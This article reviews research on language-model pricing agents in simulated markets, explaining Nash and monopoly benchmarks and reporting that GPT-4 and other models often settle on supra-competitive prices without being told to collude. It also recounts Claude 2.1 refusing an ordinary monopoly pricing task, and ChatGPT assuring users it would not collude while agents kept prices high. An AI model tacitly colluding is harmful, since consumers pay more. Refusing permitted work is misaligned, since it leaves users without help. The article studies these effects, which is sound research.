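# Price collusion by language-model agents in simulated markets

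## Price competition, collusion and how the experiments work

A language-model pricing agent is a program that sets a seller's price. Each period it sends a large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, the seller's goal, the recent history of the market and the agent's earlier notes, then charges the price the model returns. Since early 2024, economists and computer scientists have had two or more of these agents compete in simulated markets for hundreds of rounds. The agents often charge more than they would be expected to under competition, although nobody told them to collude. Some researchers think the agents collude tacitly, some think the prices are high for other reasons, and some think the effect appears only when the sellers are alike.

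Firms already use software to set many prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped set prices for about a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon. Language models are a newer pricing tool, but *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand platform Xianyu among the companies that have recently adopted generative AI for pricing. It is unsettled how much harm self-learning algorithms do by colluding. *Algorithmic Competition* (2023), a background note by the OECD secretariat for competition authorities, described the size of the threat as disputed and said that few actual cases were known to the secretariat.

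To call a price too high, one has to know what competition would have produced. That takes a little economics.

### Competing in prices and in quantities

In Joseph Bertrand's 1883 model, sellers of an identical product set their prices at the same time, and every buyer chooses the cheapest. Suppose two sellers each pay 1 per unit. If both charge 1.50, either one could take the whole market by charging 1.49, and the other would then have reason to charge 1.48. The undercutting stops only at 1, where price equals cost and neither seller gains by changing its price.

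That resting point is a Nash equilibrium of a single round, a set of prices from which no seller gains by changing its own price alone. Researchers use the price at this equilibrium, called the Nash price, as the competitive benchmark. Any price above it is supra-competitive, whatever the cause.

In Cournot competition, each seller decides how much to bring to market, and the total quantity determines the price. Suppose there are two sellers, the price equals 4 minus the total quantity, and cost is again 1. In the Nash equilibrium each seller brings 1 unit, the price is 2 and each earns 1. If the sellers together held output down to 1.5 units, the price would rise to 2.50 and each would earn 1.125. Collusion therefore takes the form of low output. Competition still leaves the sellers some profit even though their goods are identical, whereas Bertrand sellers with the same costs and buyers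 would compete the price down to 1.

### The logit duopoly

When sellers offer identical goods, a price cut of one cent wins every buyer. Most of the experiments instead use a logit duopoly, in which buyers see the two sellers' products as somewhat different, so a price cut wins only some of the rival's customers. The design comes from research on Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm that keeps a table of estimated long-run payoffs for each action in each situation. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used this market to show that Q-learning programs can arrive at prices above the competitive level, and Fish and colleagues tested language models in it with the same parameters.

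Seller 1's sales in a round are

$$q_1 = 100 \times \frac{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

and its profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁, because each unit costs 1. It helps to think of 100 potential buyers. The parameter a, set to 2 for both sellers, stands for the quality of the product. The parameter a₀, set to 0, stands for the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter μ, set to 0.25, measures how different the two products are: as μ shrinks towards zero they become perfect substitutes and the market turns into Bertrand's.

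A seller who raises its price a little earns more on each unit it still sells and loses some buyers. With logit demand the two effects cancel when

$$p - 1 = \frac{\mu}{1-s}$$

where s is the seller's share of the 100 buyers. Solving this with both sellers at the same price gives the Nash price, about 1.47. Each seller then serves about 47 buyers and earns 22.29, and roughly 6 buyers in 100 go without.

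The monopoly price is the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit, as if one owner controlled them both. That owner loses a sale only when a buyer leaves altogether, not when a buyer switches between its two products. The share in the formula becomes the two sellers' combined share, 2s, so the solution rises to about 1.92. At this price, each product sells 36.5 units and earns 33.75, while 27 buyers in 100 buy nothing. These two prices have become standard reference points, and *Faithful yet Collusive* (September 2026) still uses them.

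The price index places any observed price between the two benchmarks:

$$\text{price index} = \frac{p - p^{\text{Nash}}}{p^{\text{monopoly}} - p^{\text{Nash}}}$$

It is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. If both sellers charge 1.70, the index is 0.50.

Some studies use other scales, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Calvano and colleagues apply the same formula to profits instead of prices. On their scale, two sellers at 1.70 score 0.71, because profit rises quickly just above the Nash price and flattens out near the monopoly price. If both sellers charge 2.10, which is above the monopoly price, their price index is about 1.4, but their profit index falls to 0.80 because they lose so many buyers. Another group reports the percentage by which prices exceed the Nash price, which is 31 percent at this market's monopoly price.

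### When a high price can last

Each seller would prefer that both charge 1.92 rather than 1.47. But in a single round, neither has a reason to keep its price at 1.92. If seller 2 charges this monopoly price, seller 1's best reply is about 1.66, by the same balancing condition.

| Situation | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the Nash price | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.29 | 22.29 |
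| Both at the monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| Seller 1 makes its best cut | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.17 | 20.08 |

The cut raises seller 1's sales from 36.5 units to 62. If seller 1 cut its price further, to 1.47, it would sell 78 units but earn only 36.8. Seller 2, which kept its price up, ends the round worse off than under ordinary competition. This is the pattern of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by defecting but both do badly when both defect.

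Repetition changes the calculation because seller 2 can respond to a price cut in the next round. The simplest response is the grim trigger, in which a seller charges the monopoly price until someone cuts their price, then charges the Nash price forever. The threat is credible because once one seller charges the Nash price, the other can do no better than to charge it too.

Whether the threat is enough depends on the discount factor, written δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a seller puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. Staying at the monopoly price earns 33.75 in every round, which is worth 33.75/(1 − δ) in total. Cutting earns 41.17 once and 22.29 in every later round. Staying is at least as good when

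$$\frac{33.75}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 41.17 + \frac{22.29\,\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which rearranges to

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{41.17-33.75}{41.17-22.29} \approx 0.39$$

This is the critical discount factor, which Calvano and colleagues put at about 40 percent. Their programs had a discount factor of 0.95, at which staying is worth 675 and cutting about 465, so the temptation to cut is weak. At 0.35, cutting is worth more than staying, 53.2 against 51.9.

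The threshold of 0.39 applies to the monopoly price enforced by the grim trigger. A milder punishment requires a higher discount factor. If the sellers return to the monopoly price after a single round at the Nash price, a seller that undercuts gains 7.42 now and loses 11.46 a round later, so δ must be at least 0.65. Two sellers can sustain a lower price of 1.60 with the grim trigger when δ is only about 0.10, because they gain little by undercutting a price that is already close to the competitive one.

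According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria of a repeated game, including many that are better for all the players than the one-round equilibrium. Rational sellers can therefore sustain high prices without an explicit agreement, but the theorem is a poor tool for forecasting whether they will. At a discount factor of 0.95, the Nash price, the monopoly price and every price in between are all possible equilibria. The theorem doesn't predict which one sellers will reach or explain how sellers who never talk would settle on the same one. It also leaves out learning. Bichler and colleagues note that no comprehensive theory explains when learning algorithms reach an equilibrium, when they collude and when their prices simply cycle.

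The argument also assumes that the sellers don't both know which round is the last, which matters for experiments of fixed length. If they do know, neither can threaten anything in that round, so both charge the Nash price. That removes the threat from the round before, so they charge the Nash price there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fish and colleagues run 300 rounds, but they don't list the number of rounds among the contents of the agent's instructions.

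### Tacit, explicit, or merely high

Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) opens with two merchants who meet in a tavern to discuss raising their prices together, then decide not to risk it because price-fixing is illegal. Going ahead would have been explicit collusion, in which sellers communicate to arrange high prices or divide up a market. In tacit collusion, sellers neither communicate nor make an agreement. Each seller keeps its price high because it expects retaliation if it cuts, as in the grim trigger strategy.

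Everyone in the field accepts this distinction. It is harder to say whether high prices alone amount to collusion when software sets them, and researchers use two definitions that differ on this point.

One definition of autonomous algorithmic collusion is based on outcomes. Fish and colleagues take it from Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn, who use the term algorithmic collusion whenever learning algorithms produce supra-competitive outcomes, such as high prices, that no human designed them to produce. Abada and colleagues deliberately kept the definition broad because they thought it was too early for a precise one.

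The other definition is based on strategy. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for deviating. Harrington, who later helped write the broad definition, gives the example of a government that sets a minimum price above the competitive level, which makes prices supra-competitive even though nobody has colluded.

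Pricing software raises less obvious problem cases than a price floor does. Suppose two programs charge 1.92 in every round whatever the other does. They collude if collusion is defined by outcome but not if it is defined by strategy, because either could cut its price to 1.66 and gain 7.42 a round without the other reacting. Real algorithms have behaved somewhat like this. Waltman and Kaymak reported in 2008 that Q-learning programs in a Cournot market held output below the Nash level, which they called collusion. Calvano and colleagues point out that output fell even further when the programs had no memory and gave no weight to the future. Such programs cannot be carrying out threats, so they had probably failed to learn the best strategy.

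High prices can also arise without threats when one seller sensibly uses a *no-regret* algorithm, a learning rule that over time earns about as much as the best single price would have in hindsight. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves that, in a logit market where the competitive price is low, a seller who picks prices uniformly at random can earn good profits against such a learner. These random prices are far above the competitive level on average, and they can't serve as punishment because they don't depend on what the rival does.

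What an experiment can prove depends on the definition of collusion. A run that ends at a price of 1.80 is enough to show collusion under the outcome definition, but under the strategy definition it is only a reason to look further, usually with a forced-deviation test. In this test, the experimenter makes one seller cut its price for a period and measures whether the rival responds strongly enough to make the cut unprofitable. In the logit duopoly at the monopoly price, the response would have to reduce the first seller's later profit by more than 7.42.

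Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, defend judging collusion by its outcome. They argue that elevated prices are what hurts consumers, and that nobody can fully trace how a language model arrives at a price. Competition authorities can't inspect the thinking of human executives either, and they manage without doing so. Outcome is a sound measure of harm, but the models' opacity is a weak reason to skip the forced-deviation test, which uses only prices. Whether high prices come from mistakes or from the threat of punishment also affects how long they are likely to last. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to drop software that plainly fails to maximise profit, so prices that are high by mistake should not last. If punishment holds the prices up, a firm gains nothing by replacing its program on its own, and the high prices could persist for years.

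Harrington explains that liability under American law depends on whether competitors reached an agreement, rather than on either of these definitions, and that plaintiffs who succeed nearly always have evidence that the firms communicated.

### What a pricing agent does in one round

The agent that Fish and colleagues built is a good model of the type. A language model keeps no memory from one call to the next, so the program around it has to supply everything afresh in each round. A round goes like this:

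1. The program opens the prompt with a prompt prefix, a few plain sentences that state the goal. In the main experiments the top priority is to set prices that "maximize the user's profit in the long run". Experimenters vary this part and hold the rest of the prompt fixed.
2. It adds the cost of a unit and a price ceiling, an upper limit meant to keep the model away from absurd prices. The ceiling is 2.34 times the monopoly price, or about 4.50. Hardly anyone would buy at even two-thirds of that, so the limit leaves the whole interesting range open.
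3. It adds the market history for up to 100 past rounds: both sellers' prices, and the agent's own sales and profit.
4. It adds two sets of notes, "plans" and "insights", which the model wrote in the previous round for its own later use.
5. The model explains its reasoning, writes new plans and insights, and names a price.
6. Once both agents have named a price, the simulator works out sales and profits from the demand formula and adds a line to each agent's history.

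Suppose an agent charged 1.80 in the last round and its rival charged 1.70. The new line in the agent's history shows both prices, the 34.00 units it sold and its profit of 27.20. The agent does not see that the rival earned 35.51. It also does not see the demand formula, so it cannot calculate that it would have earned 30.42 by matching the rival's price. It has to work out from past rounds how buyers respond to prices.

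The prompt also deliberately omits any advice to retaliate or to avoid price wars, and any hint that the competitor is a computer program, let alone one running the same model. The agents can communicate only through their prices. Fish and colleagues multiply all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, in case a model responds differently to particular numbers. They divide the factor out before comparing results. They also repeat every set-up many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

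The language models in these experiments have no direct equivalent of the discount factor written into a Q-learning program's code. In the main experiments, the model gets only the words "in the long run". To make some sellers more patient than others, Keppo and colleagues change the time horizon over which the prompt asks the agent to maximise profit. The threshold of 0.39 therefore describes what rational sellers could sustain in this market. An experimenter has to infer how patient a given model is from its prices.

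Language models allow two kinds of inspection that human subjects do not. The agent writes down its reasons before setting each price, although several studies have warned against taking such explanations at face value. The experimenter can also reset a finished run to any round, replace an agent's notes or force a different price, and continue the simulation from there.

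## The view that language-model sellers collude without being told to

Fish and colleagues argue that language models can collude without being told to. In their experiments, two sellers use the same model to set prices and ask it only for long-run profit. Prices settle well above the Nash price. The agents write that they want to avoid a price war, and when the researchers add that concern to an agent's notes, the agent charges more. When one seller cuts its price, the other tends to cut too. Changing the wording of the prompt changes prices substantially, although no version mentions cooperating with the rival. If the argument is right, merchants who mean to compete could end up charging cartel-like prices without knowing it.

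Researchers also had a practical reason to test language models. Q-learning programs need long training, and competitors can exploit them. In an April 2025 talk, Fish and colleagues argued that language models avoid both problems. The models come already trained, so a small shop could start using one immediately.

The main experiments date from December 2023 and January 2024. The August 2026 version of the paper adds a test of a much newer model, and other researchers have used the same design with models from other companies.

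### The duopoly experiment

Testing a seller for collusion reveals little if it can't find the right price without a rival. Five models therefore first set prices as monopolists with a single product, for which the best price is about 1.80. Each model had three runs of 300 rounds. Only GPT-4 (version 0613) found the best price in every run, and from round 101 onwards it earned 99 percent of the greatest possible profit in 96 percent of rounds. GPT-3.5 settled on a steady price in only one run, and that price was wrong. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused the task in two runs, objecting in one that its advice could "potentially manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers".

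GPT-4 reached the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes on plans and insights from round to round, but in only 6 of 12 when those notes were erased after every round.

For the main experiment, they put two GPT-4 agents into the logit duopoly and varied only the prompt prefix. After the usual long-run profit goal, both versions encourage the agent to explore many pricing strategies. They differ in what comes next:

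- P1 repeats the profit goal and adds that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability".
- P2 allows risky or aggressive experiments and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Each version ran 21 times, seven at each of the three currency scales, with the same prefix for both sellers in a run. The reported prices and profits are averages over the last 50 rounds.

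Prices ended above the Nash level under both P1 and P2. With P2, the average price was 1.69 and each seller earned an average of 28.62 a round, which gives a price index of 0.48 and a profit index of 0.55. With P1, prices were substantially higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and the sellers' total profit came close to the monopoly level. A price gap this large would almost never arise by chance (p < 0.00001). The profit gap is less certain (p < 0.05), partly because pricing above the monopoly level reduces profit.

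P2 includes a sentence about demand that P1 leaves out. This sentence seems to work by making undercutting more prominent, since the model already knows that undercutting sells more. In September 2025, the researchers asked agents with no market history whether pricing below a competitor will typically sell more. Agents with either prefix answered yes in 20 out of 20 trials.

P1 produces higher prices, but P2 is better evidence that the sellers collude without being told to. P1 warns agents against undermining profitability, which could explain why they hesitate to cut prices. P2 all but recommends undercutting, yet the sellers still settled on prices about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

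### What the agents wrote about price wars

The paper's broad definition of collusion requires only high prices, but the paper also examines whether the agents kept prices high because they expected rivals to retaliate against cuts. Prices can't show this as long as nobody cuts them, so the paper also analyzes the agents' written plans.

The 42 runs produced 88,419 sentences of plans, split almost evenly between the two prefixes. Of these, 239 contained "price war" or "pricing war", and about 60 percent of those 239 came from P1 agents.

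An agent that mentions a price war might be planning to start one or trying to avoid one, so the researchers sorted the 239 sentences by meaning. They used an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a long list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They built one reference point from four sentences such as "Avoid a price war" and another from four sentences such as "Start a price war", then checked which one each sentence was closer to. By this measure, 221 leaned towards avoiding a price war. The method also sorted all 14 sentences in a validation test correctly, but eight of those had been used to build the reference points, so only six were a real test.

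The obvious weakness of this explanation is that only about one in 370 sentences in the agents' plans mentions a price war. It would be odd for an idea they write down so rarely to explain prices in every round.

To get around this, the researchers sorted all 88,419 sentences into 20 groups by meaning and compared how often each group appeared under each prefix. The group most typical of P2 is about continuing to undercut the competitor, while the group most typical of P1 is about keeping prices within a range that has been profitable. More generally, P2 agents write more about exploring and undercutting, and P1 agents write more about holding prices steady and reacting to the rival. This fits the price difference between the two prefixes, but wanting to keep a profitable price isn't the same as fearing retaliation, since a monopolist with no rivals would write much the same thing.

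### Changing the notes and running the round again

An agent could write about price wars without the writing affecting its price. The researchers tested for an effect with a method they call implantation. They reset a finished run to an early round, replace the agent's plan with a sentence of their own, erase the agent's insights so that nothing contradicts the new plan, and let the agent set its price again. Then they compare the new price with the one the agent originally set in that round.

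The researchers took three sentences about price wars from plans that P1 agents had written. One is advice to "avoid constantly undercutting the competitor prices to protect profit margins" because of the risk of a price war. The researchers implanted each sentence in all 42 runs, for both sellers, in each of rounds 2 to 13, for a total of 3,024 trials. They did the same with four sentences about undercutting, for another 4,032 trials.

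| Implanted plan | All runs | P1 runs | P2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

*Average change in the agent's price, after dividing out the currency scale.*

The paper puts each overall change at about 5 percent of the monopoly markup over cost, which is a little under 0.09 on the price index.

The warning about price wars raised prices more under prefix P2, and the advice to undercut lowered them more under prefix P1. The paper concludes that P1 agents are already disposed to avoid price wars, so telling them to do so changes less. It also uses this disposition to explain why agents rarely mention price wars, since an agent could behave cautiously without saying so.

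Erasing the insights could itself have changed the price, as the paper acknowledges. But both treatments erased them, and prices moved in opposite directions. The gap of almost 0.08 between the treatments must therefore come mainly from the implanted words, which means the agents do act on their plans.

It is less clear that the agents act to avoid retaliation. All three price-war sentences also contain a direct instruction, such as to avoid drastic price drops, and an agent that followed the instruction but ignored the reason would also have raised its price. A better test would implant the instruction with and without the mention of a price war. The trials also cover only the opening rounds, when the agents are still exploring, and each records a single price. They show that a plan can raise a price, but not what keeps prices high in round 250.

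### How sellers respond to each other's prices

The other evidence on mechanism comes from the prices themselves. If sellers punish price cuts and reward increases, a seller's price should follow its rival's price from the round before. The authors estimated

$$p_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \gamma\, p_{i,t-1} + \delta\, p_{j,t-1} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

where p with the subscript i is a seller's own price, p with the subscript j is its rival's, and α allows each seller in each run to have its own usual price level. (The δ here is a regression coefficient and has nothing to do with the discount factor.) A positive δ means that a seller lowers its price after its rival does. A larger γ means that changes last longer. The authors left out the first 100 rounds and used 2,100 observations for each prefix.

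Agents with the high-price prefix, P1, responded more strongly to their rivals' prices than agents with P2 did. Under P1, δ was 0.103, while under P2 it was 0.022, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Responses also faded more slowly under P1, where γ was 0.484, than under P2, where it was 0.280. The authors interpret this as a steeper scheme of rewards and punishments, which the theory of collusion predicts where prices are highest.

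The estimated response is also too small to deter a price cut. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price and one of them makes its best cut, from 1.92 to 1.66. Under the P1 estimates, the other seller lowers its next price by about 0.027, and roughly half of that reduction carries over from each round to the next. If the first seller goes straight back to 1.92, the response costs it about 2.6 in later profit, compared with the 7.42 it gained by cutting. However, the regression mostly reflects ordinary price movements, and agents might react differently to a deep cut.

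There is also a gap between the retaliation the agents appear to fear and how they respond to price cuts. P1 agents could avoid cutting prices because they expect a price war, even if their rival would respond mildly. This mistaken fear can keep prices up as long as no agent tests it by cutting its price. The case for tacit collusion doesn't rest entirely on the fear, which the implantation trials address, or on the response, which the regression addresses.

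### Noise, unequal products and unequal prompts

The result might have occurred only because the market was so simple, so the researchers changed one feature at a time, again with GPT-4, between January and March 2024.

They first made demand unpredictable by randomly varying the appeal of buying nothing from round to round. At the monopoly price, this makes each seller's sales swing between about 34 and 38 units. In 21 runs with each prefix, prices stayed above the Nash level, and P1 sellers again charged more than P2 sellers. The result is reassuring, but the test was mild because the agents still saw each other's exact prices. In economic theory, noise threatens collusion mainly when sellers can't tell whether a rival has secretly cut its price or demand has fallen.

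In the next experiment, one seller had a better product, with a quality parameter of 2.75 instead of 2. Both sellers still charged more than their own Nash prices, and the better product sold for more. With only 12 runs for each prefix, the gap between P1 and P2 was no longer clear (p < 0.10).

Another experiment paired a P1 seller with a P2 seller, and both again charged prices above the competitive level. The P1 seller charged more than its rival but less than it would have charged against another P1 seller, and the P2 seller earned more than its P1 rival. High prices might be unstable if merchants could gain by switching from P1 to P2. The P2 seller's higher profit doesn't show that they could, because a merchant deciding whether to switch would compare its own profits with P1 and P2 against the same rival. When both sellers use P1, their joint profit is close to the monopoly level, so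 switching to P2 might or might not raise the merchant's profit.

Fish and colleagues argue that giving both sides identical prompts is less artificial than it may sound, because sellers could easily end up with them. They note that OpenAI opened a store for customised versions of ChatGPT in January 2024, and that it soon contained several that offered help with pricing.

In later tests, adding an instruction to prefer earlier profit to later profit barely changed prices from their level under P2. Later tests also included a simulated auction, in which agents often bid well below what the item was worth to them when their prompt stressed the advantage of low bids.

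### GPT-5.2, two years later

A result that held only for GPT-4, an old model, would be only of historical interest. In February 2026, the authors repeated the duopoly with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship. They set its reasoning effort to "high", which lets it work through a problem at length before answering. Both sellers used P1, again for 21 runs.

Over the last 50 rounds, the average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.19. The authors describe both as about halfway between the Nash and monopoly levels. More exactly, the price index is 0.70 and the profit index is 0.43.

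Surprisingly, the profit index is the lower of the two. If both GPT-5.2 sellers had charged 1.79 in every round, each would have earned about 32.5, for a profit index of 0.89. They earned much less because their prices varied widely around the 1.79 average, and such variation reduces profits in this market.

Some of the shortfall in profit can come from price differences between the two sellers in a run. If one charges 1.92 and the other 1.66, their average price is still 1.79, but their average profit is 30.6. Variation between runs can reduce average profit even more. Sellers who both charge 2.35 have a price index of almost 2 but earn no more than they would at the Nash price, because so many buyers leave. A few runs like that would pull the average price up and the average profit down. The medians suggest that something like this happened, since the median price of 1.72 was below the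 average price and the median profit of 29.19 was above the average profit. At these medians, the price index is about 0.55 and the profit index about 0.60, which is closer to the paper's "halfway".

GPT-5.2, a far more capable model than GPT-4, still priced above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. But the replication used only P1, the prefix that had produced the highest prices, yet the average profit was lower than GPT-4 sellers had earned with P2. Some of the GPT-5.2 sellers' high prices probably didn't benefit the sellers.

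### Other model families

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests of how language models make economic decisions, contains the broadest comparison of models. Gonczarowski and Shorrer are also co-authors. One test uses the same duopoly with the same parameters and 300 rounds, but the agent calls software tools to get market data and set its price instead of filling in a text template. Each model had 21 runs, except GPT-4.1, which had 12.

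| Model | Average price index | Standard deviation between runs | Monopoly tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.27 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 0.39 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 0.28 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.14 | 0.24 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 3 of 3 |

The index in this table counts any run below the Nash price as 0 and any run above the monopoly price as 1. A score near zero is therefore hard to interpret, because it doesn't show whether the model sometimes priced below the Nash level. The scores for the two Gemini models also need care, because those models didn't reliably find the best price even without a competitor.

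High prices evidently aren't limited to OpenAI's models. But the table also counts against the strong version of the argument, and "language models collude" is too sweeping a summary of it. In all three families, the newer models priced closer to the competitive level than the older ones, and GPT-5 priced almost exactly at that level in run after run. GPT-5 also passed every monopoly test, so its low prices weren't due to an inability to set prices well.

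The results for GPT-5 (0.04) and GPT-5.2 (0.70) are hard to reconcile. Fish and colleagues note the contrast in *EconEvals* and point out that GPT-5 ran at its default reasoning effort and with a different agent design. The model version and the instructions also differed, so we can't tell which of these changes mattered. Fish and colleagues call the *EconEvals* results on collusion preliminary. It would be useful to run both models with the same design at both levels of effort.

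In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) kept the original prompts and agent design but replaced GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3.1. He again ran each prefix 21 times. P1 sellers still charged significantly more than P2 sellers, but prices were much lower overall than with GPT-4. The average price was above the Nash price under P1 and below it under P2, and 76 percent of P1 runs ended above the Nash price, compared with 29 percent of P2 runs. The wording of the prompt therefore affected prices with both models, but only GPT-4 sellers charged high prices even when the prompt encouraged undercutting.

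Garra also repeated the analysis of mechanism, except for implantation, which would have needed many more simulations. The agents' notes resembled GPT-4's. P1 agents wrote 73.5 percent of the sentences that leaned towards avoiding a price war, and P2 agents wrote 69.7 percent of those that leaned towards starting one. The agents also wrote about price wars far more often than GPT-4 had, in 1,610 sentences.

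The price regression came out differently:

| Prefix | GPT-4: own last price | GPT-4: rival's last price | DeepSeek-V3.1: own last price | DeepSeek-V3.1: rival's last price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.484 | 0.103 | 0.919 | 0.077 |
| P2 | 0.280 | 0.022 | 0.829 | 0.165 |

With DeepSeek-V3.1, the sellers who responded more strongly to their rival's last price were the P2 sellers, whose prices were low. This weakens one step in the original argument, the inference that strong responses help support high prices, which was based on the two occurring together with GPT-4. Garra cautions that the DeepSeek-V3.1 agents settled down sooner than GPT-4, so the regression may mostly reflect prices that had stopped moving. The two sellers in a run did tend to end up at similar prices, but these were often low. Following a rival's price is compatible with competition, since sellers also do it in a price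 war.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) also supports the original result. It used similar agents, which had a full list of past prices and set a new price every round, and again found prices close to the level that maximises joint profit. When the agents were moved to Bertrand's market with identical products, prices fell but stayed well above the competitive level, even though sellers in that market have a strong incentive to undercut each other.

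The researchers also changed parts of the agent's design one at a time, with five runs for each version. It made little difference whether the model named an exact price, chose from a grid of 21 prices or gave a probability for each price on the grid. Changing what the agent could see mattered much more, and the largest reductions came from hiding the rival's prices and from replacing the round-by-round history with a summary. Results varied widely between runs, so the direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size.

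This fits the idea that the threat of retaliation supports high prices, because a seller can't easily punish a price cut it can't see. It also fits the simpler idea that an agent copies its rival when it sees the rival charging, say, 1.90, since hiding the price would stop the copying too. The agents' notes don't settle which explanation is right. When agents had full histories and could see rival prices, 96 to 99 percent of the notes discussed how to handle the rival, compared with 3 to 6 percent when agents had summaries and couldn't see rival prices. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" because of its legal meaning, and speak of high-price regimes that depend on how a firm deploys the model.

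### What the authors claim and what they leave open

Fish and colleagues make a more cautious claim than their paper's title might suggest. They say that language-model agents can quickly reach supra-competitive prices without being told to, that harmless-looking phrases change how high the prices go, and that concern about price wars contributes. They describe the agents' behaviour as consistent with rewards and punishments, but don't claim to have identified the agents' full strategy. They also don't say how much of the price increase the concern about price wars explains. The implantation effects were small, so other causes may also contribute.

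The first two claims are well supported for GPT-4, and the effect of wording has now appeared with a second model. Good evidence supports a weaker version of the third claim, that the agents' plans affect their prices and that plans containing warnings about price wars lead to higher prices. It is still unclear whether the expectation of retaliation causes the higher prices.

According to the authors, the practical danger is that nobody involved needs to have bad intentions. In October 2024, they asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller into collusion if it helped to set prices. It answered that it would not, and that such conduct was illegal and unethical. A careful merchant could ask the same question, receive the same assurance and then hand over pricing to an agent that keeps prices high. The assurance was in a sense accurate, because it was about agreements with competitors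 and the experiments involved none, but it would do little to protect the merchant's customers from high prices.

The researchers acknowledge that their market is simple and that they studied only one time horizon. They also can't trace the source of the aversion to price wars, because there is not yet a precise way to attribute a model's behaviour to particular training documents. The aversion could arise when the model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, or later, when developers train it to give answers that people rate highly.

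They speculate that models may learn to collude from their training text, which may include academic papers on collusion and published antitrust case records that explain in detail how firms keep prices high and why price wars hurt profits. If so, each new case or paper about algorithmic collusion could make later models slightly more prone to it. They have no experiment that bears on this. The lower scores of newer models in *EconEvals* show no sign of such a trend so far, although developers also changed many other things between those models.

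## The view that high prices are not proof of a cartel

Some researchers accept that language-model sellers often charge high prices but don't accept that this shows collusion. They define collusion by the sellers' strategies, specifically how they would react to a price cut, which a high price alone can't show. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) used nine language models as pricing agents, without further training, and forced price cuts to see how the agents reacted. Only GPT-5.2 gave good evidence of punishing price cuts, and it settled at cartel-like prices in just two of its eight runs.

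This objection also applies to the GPT-4 evidence. Fish and colleagues inferred punishment partly from the way each seller's price followed its rival's. But prices also move together when each seller merely picks its most profitable price for the current round, because that price falls when the rival's does.

### Other ways to reach a high price

High prices that nobody is enforcing may arise because an agent anchors on a number in its prompt. In the first round of the GPT-4 experiment, there was no market history, and the only price in the prompt besides the unit cost was the ceiling of about 4.50, three times the Nash price.

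Tran and Yu showed how strongly a model can copy a number from its prompt. By default, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, set a median price of 8.60. When they added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to every prompt, the model opened at exactly 1.34 about half the time, and its median price fell to 1.55. Since 1.34 is well below the Nash price, copying a number can look like a price war as well as collusion.

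A small pilot in *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used a price ceiling to classify markets as collusive. The study is mainly about whether agents that check each other's work and collude keep doing so after the reward for colluding ends. The pilot ran GPT-6-Luna with the P1 prefix in five logit duopoly markets for 30 rounds each. A market counted as collusive from the second round in which both prices were between about 1.70, halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price, and a ceiling of 2.31, 20 percent above the monopoly price. Three markets qualified, in rounds 13, 21 and 23. The other two did not, and their prices stayed above the monopoly price.

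Cahyono then continued the three collusive markets for 10 more rounds in three versions. Both prices were in the band in all 30 rounds when both sellers stayed, in 9 of 30 when a fresh agent replaced one seller, and in 1 of 30 when fresh agents replaced both. Prices left the band by rising, because the fresh sellers opened near the ceiling, so the lower counts are not evidence that collusion collapsed when a partner left. Cahyono judged the set-up unusable for testing whether collusion persists, because fresh agents had no competitive default to return to. Three markets are very few, but the result counts against treating a high price as a sign of collusion, since the sellers charged most when they had no history with each other.

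A high opening price explains less in longer experiments. Fish and colleagues took their results from the last 50 rounds, when the opening rounds were no longer in the agents' history. The opening price could still matter only if the agents stopped trying lower prices on the way down. This is possible, because two sellers at the monopoly price that seldom try anything lower may never notice how much a cut would earn. P1's warning about profitability could discourage such trials, while P2 encourages them. The lower prices under P2 are therefore as consistent with this explanation as with a concern about price wars.

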